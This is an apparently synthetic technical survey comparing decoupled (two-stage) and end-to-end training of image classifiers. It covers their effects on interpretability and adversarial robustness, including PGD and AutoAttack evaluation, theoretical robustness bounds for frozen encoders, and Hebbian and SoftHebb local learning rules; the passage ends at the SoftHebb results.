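# Separating feature learning from classification in neural networks: effects on interpretability, modularity and adversarial robustness

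## Two-stage and end-to-end training, and how attacks are measured

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The encoder, or feature extractor, written h, consists of the earlier layers and turns the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The head, written g, consists of the last layer or layers and turns the features into a decision. It is often a single linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the features. For an input image x, the whole classifier is g(h(x)). Engineers usually train both parts together on labelled examples, which is called end-to-end training. In two-stage, or decoupled, training, they first train the encoder without labels and then train only the head on labelled data. Researchers have recommended two-stage training for several reasons, and have not always used the term to mean the same thing.

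End-to-end training uses backpropagation to update the encoder and the head together. The network computes g(h(x)) for a batch of labelled images, and a loss function, usually cross-entropy, increases as the probability of the correct class falls. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights, then with respect to the encoder's weights, layer by layer from last to first. Each weight is moved a small step against its gradient, and the process repeats with the next batch. Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, points out that the only signal driving these updates comes from the output. Even the first layer is updated using an error propagated back through all the layers above it, so the features depend on the labels and on the state of the head.

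In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, Krotov and Hopfield (2018) trained a small network in two stages to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has 784 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 10 outputs. In the feature stage, the hidden units compete over each unlabelled image. The unit that responds most strongly shifts its weights towards the image, and a unit lower in the ranking shifts its weights away. Krotov and Hopfield then froze these weights and trained the output layer with labels, using gradient descent. The test error was 1.52%, compared with about 1.5% for a network of the same size trained end to end. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two-stage network did slightly worse than the end-to-end one.

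### What "decoupling" bundles together

Krotov and Hopfield trained the feature stage without labels, passed no error signal between layers, and froze the features before training the head. Each of these changes can be made without the others.

Backpropagation works without labels. Krotov and Hopfield mention the standard case, a network with a narrow middle layer that learns to reproduce its own input, so the input serves as the target. Layer-by-layer training can use labels. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes a supervised variant in which each new layer learns to predict the label as part of its own one-hidden-layer network before the next layer is added. Whether to freeze the encoder is a separate choice. An engineer can freeze an encoder trained with labels, or fine-tune one trained without them by continuing to adjust it together with the head on labelled data.

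Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019) come closest to a controlled comparison in *Putting An End to End-to-End*. They split a ResNet-50, a common image network, into three modules and blocked the gradient between them, so that each module learned from its own loss. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, uses no labels. Each module learns to pick out the image patch that lies below a given patch from among randomly drawn patches. On the STL-10 image dataset, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 81.9% accuracy. Contrastive predictive coding, a similar label-free method with backpropagation through the whole encoder, reached 80.5% with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between runs, so the difference is within the variation between runs. With labels, however, full backpropagation did better, reaching 71.4% compared with 65.2% for modules trained separately. An encoder with random weights reached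 27.0%.

Blocking the error signal therefore lowered accuracy by about six points in training with labels and caused no measurable loss in training without them. STL-10 has few labelled images and a large unlabelled collection that only the label-free methods could use, so the other difference, between roughly 80% and 71%, does not prove that labels spoil features. Löwe and colleagues attribute the weak supervised result to overfitting. Greedy InfoMax still uses backpropagation inside each module.

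The table places the main designs on these three axes. Hebbian features are learned with a local rule, in which the change to a connection depends only on activity at or near its layer. Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. It usually has one layer, so no error passes between layers. A linear probe is a linear head trained on a frozen encoder.

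| Design | Labels in the feature stage | Error signal between layers | Features frozen before head training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian features with a trained head | No | No | Yes |
| Sparse coding with a trained head | No | No | Yes |
| Greedy InfoMax with a linear probe | No | Only inside each module | Yes |
| Self-supervised encoder with a linear probe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned self-supervised encoder | No at first, then yes | Yes | No |
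| Ordinary supervised network | Yes | Yes | No |

The entry most easily misread is the "Yes" for error signals in self-supervised encoders. Self-supervised learning means training on a task built from unlabelled data, such as giving two altered views of the same photograph similar features or filling in masked patches. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, compares seven such encoders, including SimCLR, DINO and MoCoV3. All of them learn by backpropagation from a loss at the top of a deep network, much as a supervised network does. Results on these encoders are therefore evidence about removing labels and about freezing, but not about local learning rules. Arguments for decoupling sometimes miss this distinction.

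### From hand-built features to frozen encoders

Building features separately from the classifier is an older practice than training the two together. Before deep learning, much of the work of building a classifier went into designing features by hand, which Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) call important but labour-intensive in *Representation Learning*. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton's group, soon followed by several others, learned features without labels, one layer at a time, with each layer taking the previous layer's output as input. Researchers could then pass the finished features to a standard classifier such as a support vector machine, which is two-stage training in the strict sense, or use the stack of layers as a starting point and fine-tune all of it.

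Erhan, Bengio and colleagues reported in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010) that the best results on supervised tasks at the time involved an unsupervised component, usually pretraining. In 2012 a deep network trained end to end with labels cut the error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 26.1% to 15.3%. In 2019 Löwe and colleagues described end-to-end backpropagation of a supervised loss as the typical way to optimise a deep model. Label-free pretraining returned with large self-supervised encoders, which are trained by backpropagation. Their developers publish the weights, and other people train a small head on top or fine-tune the whole model, so the two-stage design is common again.

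### Three hopes

One hope for two-stage training is that people may find features easier to interpret if they reflect the data and no particular task. Krotov and Hopfield show 20 of their 2,000 feature detectors beside 20 from the end-to-end network, and note that their detectors record both where the ink is and where it is not. The comparison is suggestive, but 20 images of first-layer weights are weak evidence. The method also doesn't extend to deeper layers, because only weights attached directly to pixels can be displayed as images.

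The hope behind recombination is that one encoder can work with many heads. Reeve and Brown (2015), in *Modular Autoencoders for Ensemble Feature Extraction*, give the usual reasoning that features learned from unlabelled data can be reused for several tasks without retraining. They concede that learning the features and classifier together has improved accuracy on certain classification tasks, so reusing an encoder may mean lower accuracy.

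Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier err. According to one prominent theory, they work because classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on normal data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Çağatan and colleagues cite work in which such patterns were less useful to self-supervised methods than to supervised ones. An encoder trained without labels might therefore rely on them less and be more robust. Testing this requires care because measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker and the method of attack.

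### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a successful attack. For an image x with correct label y, a perturbation δ succeeds if it lies within an allowed set and the classifier's top-scoring class for x + δ is not y. The allowed set usually contains every δ whose size, in a stated norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers choose ε small enough that the true label should stay the same.

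The most common norm, written ℓ∞, measures the largest change to any single value. A digital image stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others. For ImageNet, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value moves by only about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale, but the attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels.

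Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is too high if the attack misses perturbations that a stronger one would find.

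Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested both on a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. The same seven-step attack reduced accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself and to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy. When the substitute was a copy with ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, close to the clean figure. A high score against transferred attacks alone is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

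### PGD

The attack in that experiment was projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the same machinery as training but aims it at the input. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker asks how each pixel should change to raise the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 on the 0–255 scale. Increasing the number of steps from 7 to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack that takes a single large step from the original image, lowered accuracy only to 56.1%.

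Freezing an encoder does not protect against these attacks. Freezing keeps the weights fixed, but PGD uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, which still passes through frozen layers.

PGD is also used in the best-known defence, adversarial training, in which the engineer perturbs each training image to raise the loss and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Mądry and colleagues write this as a nested problem of finding the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the maximum loss within the budget. Their network kept some accuracy under attack only because it was trained this way.

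### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to a network's robustness, and Croce and Hein (2020) identify two in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The first is that a fixed step size may not suit the network. The second, subtler reason is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it pushes the probability of the chosen class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished in almost every coordinate, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

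Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the previous ones:

- a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far;
- the same procedure with a loss built from ratios of score differences, so that rescaling the scores has no effect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
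- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

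On RobustBench's public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, adversarially trained with the help of 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Robust networks usually lose more clean accuracy than the 1.10 points separating these two. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture, and found a mean loss of 7.59 points in this setting. When a study compares two training methods and neither includes adversarial training, both networks are likely to have near-zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so a smaller perturbation budget is needed to show a difference.

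*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of this size are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair objection to using the benchmark to model real attackers, but it matters less when comparing two networks under the same conditions.

A more serious difficulty is that AutoAttack cannot reliably test some decoupled designs. RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with randomness in the forward pass, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop to produce their output. Sparse coding typically computes its features with such a loop. Networks whose units compete can also mislead gradient-based attacks, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. One leaderboard entry keeps only the most active units in each layer. AutoAttack measured its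 robust accuracy at 18.50%, but a more intensive run of AutoAttack's component attacks, with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered it to 7.40%.

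## What theory says about a classifier built on fixed features

AutoAttack and similar attacks test one finished classifier at a time. But engineers often plan to put several heads on a frozen encoder, including some not yet trained, and want to know in advance how robust any of them could be. Theory provides a lower limit on the loss that any head on the encoder can achieve under attack, and guarantees that a particular linear head keeps its decision when the perturbation is below a certain size. Both results apply to any encoder, whether or not it was trained with labels.

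### Collisions

*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) derives the limit from pairs of inputs. Suppose u is an image of a 3, v is an image of a 7, and an attacker may change each by at most ε. If the attacker can turn u into ũ and v into ṽ so that the encoder h gives both the same features, h(ũ) = h(ṽ), then the head receives the same vector for two different digits. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to "3", it can assign at most 0.2 to "7". For any head, however well trained, the probabilities of a correct answer on the two images under attack therefore add up to at most 1.

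The smallest budget that makes such a collision possible is the induced distance between u and v:

ε*(u, v) = min max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖), over all ũ and ṽ with h(ũ) = h(ṽ)

Without an encoder, the attacker does best by moving both images to the midpoint between them, so the induced distance is half the ordinary distance. The same move works with any encoder, because identical inputs have identical features. An encoder can therefore lower the induced distance but cannot raise it.

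To extend this from pairs to a whole dataset, Bhagoji and colleagues draw a conflict graph. Each example is a node, and a line joins two examples of different classes if their induced distance is within the budget. Let q_v be the probability of a correct answer on example v under the worst allowed perturbation. If a line joins u and v, then q_u + q_v ≤ 1. For any set of probabilities that satisfies all these constraints, there is a head that achieves it, so finding the lowest possible loss is a convex optimisation problem over the q's. For example, if the only conflicts are between one 7 and three 3s, the head that makes the fewest errors has q = 0 on the 7 and q = 1 on each 3. The head with the lowest cross-entropy has q = 1/4 on the 7 and q = 3/4 on each 3.

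The conflict graph comes from earlier work on raw inputs, *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021). *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) had derived related limits using optimal transport, and computed the best attack by matching points of one class with points of the other. These raw-input limits follow from how close the classes are to each other, so they hold for every classifier, including those trained end to end and those that make no errors on clean data. The 2023 bound, which covers two classes, adds the loss that comes from fixing the encoder. With more classes, several examples can collide at one point, so *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the raw-input version with hypergraphs, in which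 one edge can join more than two examples.

### The linear case

For a linear encoder and an ℓ2 budget, the induced distance has a simple formula. Let h(x) = Mx + k, and let the attacker add δ to u and δ′ to v. A collision requires M(u + δ) = M(v + δ′), which rearranges to M(δ − δ′) = M(v − u). The singular value decomposition, with zero singular values left out, writes M as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the input space, and they span everything the encoder keeps. The remaining factor UΣ rotates and rescales but merges nothing, so it cancels:

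Vᵀ(δ − δ′) = Vᵀ(v − u)

Multiplying by Vᵀ never lengthens a vector. The length of Vᵀ(v − u) is therefore at most the length of δ − δ′, which is at most 2ε. The attacker reaches this limit by setting δ = ½VVᵀ(v − u) and δ′ = −δ, which gives

ε*(u, v) = ½‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖

The attacker ignores every direction that the encoder discards and moves each input halfway toward the other along the directions it keeps. For example, u = (0, 0) and v = (6, 8) lie 10 apart.

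| What the encoder keeps | u moves to | v moves to | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| First coordinate only | (3, 0) | (3, 8) | 3 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 4) | (6, 4) | 4 |

When the perturbation budget is between 3 and 5, some classifier can separate these two points robustly, but no head that uses only the first coordinate can. The singular values do not appear in the formula, so multiplying the features by 1,000 or 0.001 leaves the induced distance unchanged.

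A ReLU layer, which replaces negative values with zero, also maps some different inputs to the same output. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of a pair of ReLUs applied to u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Without the ReLUs, an attacker must move each input by about 6.02 to make them identical. With the ReLUs, moving each by 5 is enough. The attacker moves u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and the ReLUs map both to (4, 0). The second coordinate of v doesn't need to change because it is already negative and the ReLU sets it to zero.

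### What the bound shows on small networks

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit for two-class problems drawn from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Their main network has fully connected layers of 300, 200 and 2 units. They froze it after successive layers and asked how well the best possible head could do on the training images, with ℓ2 budgets from 2 to 6. For networks with ReLUs, the search for collisions is not convex. Their algorithm starts at the midpoint, solves a convex problem within the region where no ReLU switches on or off, and then crosses into a neighbouring region if that can lower the budget. It may miss collisions, but a missed collision only removes a constraint, so the computed loss is still a valid lower bound. A version of PGD adapted to the same search found far fewer collisions.

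Fixing the first linear layer already raised the minimum loss above that for raw inputs, and fixing the first ReLU layer raised it much further. The second linear layer, from 300 units to 200, added little. The second ReLU layer added a measurable amount, mainly in the network with ordinary training. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had a higher minimum loss. A linear convolutional layer did not raise the loss, since its output has more dimensions than the image. The pattern fits the formula for the linear case, where each discarded direction makes collisions easier.

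Encoders from adversarially trained networks had lower minimum losses than encoders from ordinary ones. The gain shrank as the training budget grew, and some layers trained against a larger budget were less robust than those trained against a smaller one. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the output, produced noticeably different first layers from the standard method, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU layer.

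All these encoders came from networks trained end to end with labels, so the results concern width, activation functions and adversarial training, and do not compare features learned with labels to features learned without them. They do show how discarding information early can hurt two-stage training. An engineer who compresses images before knowing the task cannot tell which pairs of images will later have different labels, and a classification head cannot restore a direction that the encoder has dropped.

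An encoder that merges no two inputs scores exactly as well on the bound as raw pixels, however erratic its features are, because the theorem allows any head, including heads far too intricate to train. Leaky ReLUs and sigmoids, for example, never merge inputs that were still distinct. A good score therefore means only that the encoder has not ruled out robustness.

Heads of limited sensitivity also have trouble separating features that nearly coincide. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, considers heads whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two feature vectors. If such a head puts two images on opposite sides of its threshold, each by a margin m, their features must lie at least 2m/L apart. A head can still classify both images correctly if their features differ at all, but closer features force a smaller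 margin. Small separations still seem to matter in practice. On chest X-rays, linear heads missed 30.1% of the positive images that were more similar to their nearest negatives than to their nearest positives, compared with 16.5% of the other positives.

### A guarantee from smoothness and margin

The positive result needs an encoder with a known limit on its sensitivity. An encoder has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the features by more than L times that distance. Suppose a linear head computes the score w_i · h(x) + b_i for each class i, and class i leads class j by a margin m. A perturbation δ moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. It can then change the difference between the two scores by at most L‖δ‖ times ‖w_i − w_j‖. As long as

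‖δ‖ < m / (L‖w_i − w_j‖)

class i stays ahead of class j. To cover all classes, one takes the smallest such value over the rivals j. With a margin of 2, a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a weight difference of norm 4, the guaranteed radius is 2/(10 × 4) = 0.05. That is a tenth of the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10.

A classifier's robustness can be bounded by analysing its encoder and head separately. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the result for any head. If the head's prediction stays the same under feature shifts of up to ε, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, then the whole classifier's prediction stays the same under input shifts of up to ε/L. They fairly call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but it is widely useful. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) applies the version for linear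 heads to encoders built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) derives that version with a computer-checked proof.

For ordinary networks the guarantee is usually too weak to use. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers that can each double distances give a bound of 1,024. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this product is typically much larger than the true constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two CIFAR-10 networks that both reach 45% clean accuracy. The bound is 7,618.8 for the network with ordinary training and 15.2 for the one trained under a constraint. If encoders had these values as their constants, the margin and weights in the example above would guarantee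 radii of about 0.00007 and 0.03. The constrained network also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

Lowering L does not by itself increase the certified radius. Dividing all the features by ten divides both L and the margin by ten, so the radius does not change. Robustness requires margins that are large relative to the encoder's sensitivity. A certificate of this kind covers only stability. As Brau and colleagues note, a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image will be certified to stay wrong on nearby images.

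The guarantee becomes tighter if L‖δ‖ is replaced with the largest shift in the features that an attack actually achieves on a given image. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves this version for linear heads on any pretrained encoder and tests it on adversarially trained ones. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.2%, but only 13.4% of the images met the condition. Every image that met it was robust. The condition is therefore sufficient but far from necessary.

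Nern and colleagues also show that large head weights loosen the bound on how much the loss can rise under attack. When they penalised the weights of the same CIFAR-10 head, leaving the encoder unchanged, the attack raised cross-entropy loss by 0.46 instead of 0.74. The type of head matters too. Khan and colleagues trained a small MNIST encoder with labels, froze it, and attacked it with different heads on top. Changing the decision took an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.91 with a linear head and 1.57 with a head that picks the class of the nearest stored prototype. A training penalty on the encoder's sensitivity raised these figures to 1.79 and 2.93, although on CIFAR-10 it made no difference to the prototype head under the same attack. The encoders exceeded the intended constant on 25% of sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10, so the theorem does not certify these results. All the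 attacks relied on gradients, so some of the prototype head's advantage could be due to gradient obfuscation.

### An illustration with two features

The limit and the guarantee apply to a given encoder. They don't establish whether learning the encoder without labels, before training the classifier, tends to produce a better one, but a small invented example shows how it could.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, A and B, and the two classes are equally common. A averages +2 in the first class and −2 in the second, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class. B averages +0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.03 within each class. The noise in A is independent of the noise in B. B's two averages are much closer together than A's, but B separates the classes more reliably because its noise is small relative to the gap between them. In this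 respect, B resembles the non-robust features that researchers have looked for in image datasets.

The best linear classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. This gives A a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and B a weight of 0.1/0.0009, or about 111. The classifier's score averages 12.11 for the positive class with a standard deviation of 3.48, so the average lies 3.48 standard deviations above zero, and clean accuracy is about 99.97%. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.2, the score can fall by 0.2 × (0.5 + 111.1) = 22.3, nearly all of it through B. At worst, the average drops to −10.2 and accuracy to about 0.2%.

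A two-stage design might begin with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance without using labels. Over both classes together, A has a variance of 8 and B about 0.011, so the top component is almost exactly A. If the encoder keeps only this component, the best head has a clean accuracy of about 84%. The attacker can now lower the average only from 2 to about 1.8, and the standard deviation is still near 2, so accuracy under attack is about 82%.

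Measured as in the guarantee, the distance from the average positive example to the decision boundary has grown from 0.11 to 2.0, even though the encoder has discarded information. This is consistent with the collision bound, which applies only to the best possible head under attack. Discarding B could not improve that head, but it kept ordinary training from producing a head that relies on B.

An accuracy of 82% is about as good as any classifier can do here. Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2021 that for two Gaussian classes like these, the best classifier under attack is linear and the attacker's best strategy is to shift each class towards the other. A shift of 0.1 makes B useless, so the best classifier ignores it. An engineer who had labels and knew the attacker's budget would arrive at the same classifier through adversarial training. Principal component analysis led to it without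 using either, but only because the feature with the most variance also happened to be the robust one.

### When the illustration fails

The component with the most variance can be useless for classification. If we add a third number, C, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 in both classes, its variance of 25 makes it the top component. C could be the overall brightness of a photograph when brightness is unrelated to the label. An encoder that keeps one component now discards A as well as B, and every head on it has a clean accuracy of 50%.

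The opposite failure occurs when the label-free stage keeps B and the head uses it. If the encoder in the original example keeps both components, it only rotates the data, so a head trained on clean examples recovers the first classifier exactly, with 99.97% accuracy on clean data and 0.2% under attack. A change of units can cause the same failure even when the encoder keeps only one component. If B is recorded in units a hundred times smaller, its averages become ±10 and its standard deviation becomes 3. The physical quantity and the attacker's ability to change it stay the same, but B now has the larger variance and dominates the top component. Clean accuracy is again about 99.97%, and accuracy under attack is below 0.1%.

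Self-supervised methods choose features by criteria other than variance, but they raise the same question. Methods that match altered views of a photograph tend to keep whatever survives the alterations, and nothing in the objective removes a faint but reliable pattern that does. Having fewer features does not necessarily mean having fewer weaknesses. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that concentrating a network's activity in a few neurons or a few directions made it less robust, and that weaknesses acquired in pretraining carried over to later tasks. An engineer can also design features to be robust. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds features from a graph of the dataset and proves bounds on how far a perturbation can move them. That robustness comes from how the features are constructed, and a label-free objective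 does not automatically provide it.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves that some two-layer networks minimise the ordinary pretraining loss and still leave the later head vulnerable, under both supervised pretraining and contrastive learning, one of the view-matching methods. In the paper's model, an input mixes many underlying features, of which only a few are active at once. If a hidden unit responds to several features, one active feature can switch it on, and an attacker can then change its output by perturbing the inactive ones. The proof does not show that training always finds such networks, but Xing and colleagues report that contrastive encoders trained without attacks were also vulnerable in their experiments.

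Training an encoder without labels therefore does not guarantee robustness, and a carefully trained head can only partly compensate for a fragile encoder. Xing and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 pretrained without attacks. With an ordinary last layer, the network had 95.5% clean accuracy and 0.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Adversarially training only the last layer raised robust accuracy to 10.9% but lowered clean accuracy to 47.7%.

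## Features learned by local rules, with a trained classifier on top

Xing and colleagues' fragile encoder learned its features by backpropagation, as almost all encoders in use do. The purest local learning rules use neither labels nor an error signal from the output. If either of those signals causes the fragility, features learned without them should be more robust to attack. The experiments that test this are small, and most use a single hidden layer and images of handwritten digits. They also remove labels, backpropagation and joint training at once, so a difference in robustness from a network trained by backpropagation doesn't by itself show which of these mattered.

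### From Hebb's rule to competing units

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. If an input xᵢ reaches a unit with output y through a weight wᵢ, the rule reads

Δwᵢ = η · y · xᵢ

where η is a small learning rate. The trouble, as Zhou (2022) points out in *Activation Learning by Local Competitions*, is that the weights can grow without limit. A larger weight produces a larger output, which increases the weight again. Erkki Oja's version of 1982 subtracts a term that grows with the output:

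Δwᵢ = η · y · (xᵢ − y · wᵢ)

The weight vector now settles at length 1 and points along the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. A second unit with the same rule would learn the same direction, so a layer can learn many different features only if its units compete.

In the biological version of Krotov and Hopfield's algorithm, the hidden units inhibit one another until only a few remain active. The computer has to simulate this contest for every image before it can change a weight, which is slow. Their fast version skips the contest and ranks the units by their total input, w · x. In its simplest form the update is

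Δwᵢ = η · g · (xᵢ − (w · x) · wᵢ)

The bracketed term is the same as in Oja's rule, and a unit's rank sets its g. The top unit has g = 1, so its weights move towards the image. One lower-ranked unit, usually the runner-up, has g = −Δ, so its weights move away from the image, with Δ at 0.4 for MNIST and 0.3 for CIFAR-10. Every other unit has g = 0 and does not change. Pushing the runner-up away keeps two units with similar weights from learning the same feature. The published networks used a variant in which the fourth powers of a unit's weights, rather than the squares, add up to 1.

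The network that matched end-to-end training on MNIST had a test error of 49.25% on CIFAR-10, against 44.74% for the end-to-end network. Pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always blank and don't help identify the digit, but the end-to-end network had large weights on them. Krotov and Hopfield suggested that an attacker could use these weights. Their own features had weights of zero on those pixels, but they ran no attack to test whether this made a difference.

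### SoftHebb's update rule

Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, replaced the ranking with a graded competition, and did run an attack. Each image enters the network scaled to length 1. Unit k computes uₖ = wₖ · x, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

yₖ = b^(uₖ + βₖ) / Σₗ b^(uₗ + βₗ)

Here βₖ is the unit's bias, and the base b controls how sharp the competition is. As b grows, the share of the strongest unit approaches 1 and the rule turns into a "hard" winner-take-all, where only the winner learns. For their main MNIST runs, Moraitis and colleagues settled on a base of 1,000. Each weight then changes by

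Δwᵢₖ = η · yₖ · (xᵢ − uₖ · wᵢₖ)

Every quantity on the right-hand side belongs to either the input or the receiving unit, except the softmax normalisation. In a brain, neighbouring neurons could provide this normalisation by inhibiting each other.

A layer with two units shows how the rules differ. Suppose their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the input is (0.6, 0.8), so that the second unit responds more strongly, at 0.8 against 0.6. With a base of 1,000 and equal biases, the softmax gives it a share of about 0.80. One update with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to these weights:

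| Rule | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard winner-take-all | (1, 0) | (0.06, 1) |
| Krotov and Hopfield, simplest form, Δ = 0.4 | (1, −0.03) | (0.06, 1) |
| SoftHebb, base 1,000 | (1, 0.02) | (0.05, 1) |

The winner turns towards the input under all three rules. The loser doesn't move under the first rule, turns away from the input under the second, and turns towards it under SoftHebb at about a third of the winner's speed.

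### The layer as a mixture model

The softmax also gives the layer a statistical meaning. Suppose the images follow a mixture model, in which each image comes from one of K hidden causes, such as "a 4 with an open top", and images from the same cause scatter around a typical image. Moraitis and colleagues show that the best-fitting weight vector for cause k is the average of its images, scaled to length 1, and that the best bias is the logarithm of how often the cause occurs. With these values, yₖ is the probability that cause k produced the image. The expected SoftHebb update is also approximately zero at these values, so a layer that reaches them stays there.

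The derivation assumes that the causes overlap very little, that the pixels are independent given the cause, and that the number of causes is known, although in practice the engineer chooses the number of units. It shows that the right weights are a fixed point of the rule, but not that training reaches them from every starting point.

Moraitis and colleagues argue that the layer reduces cross-entropy with respect to the labels, although it is trained without them. As in the example with features A and B, this depends on how the labels happen to relate to the causes. If every cause is a particular digit in a particular handwriting style, a good model of the causes is also a good model of the digits. MNIST comes close to this, since images of the same digit in the same style lie near each other in pixel space. When Moraitis and colleagues gave each of 2,000 units the label of the digit for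 which it won most often, with no trained classifier, accuracy was 96.31%. Photographs do not cluster by subject in this way, so the argument is much weaker for them.

### SoftHebb under attack

For the main comparison, Moraitis and colleagues trained 2,000 SoftHebb units on MNIST for 100 passes through the data, froze them, and trained a linear head with labels. The opponent was a network with a hidden layer of the same size, trained end to end by backpropagation. The end-to-end network was the more accurate one on clean images:

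| Dataset | SoftHebb with a linear head | Backpropagation, same size | Attacked with PGD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.80% | 98.65% | Yes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.46% | 90.55% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.27% | Not given | No |

They describe the CIFAR-10 figure as preliminary. For a sense of scale, Krotov and Hopfield's end-to-end network of this size reached about 55%.

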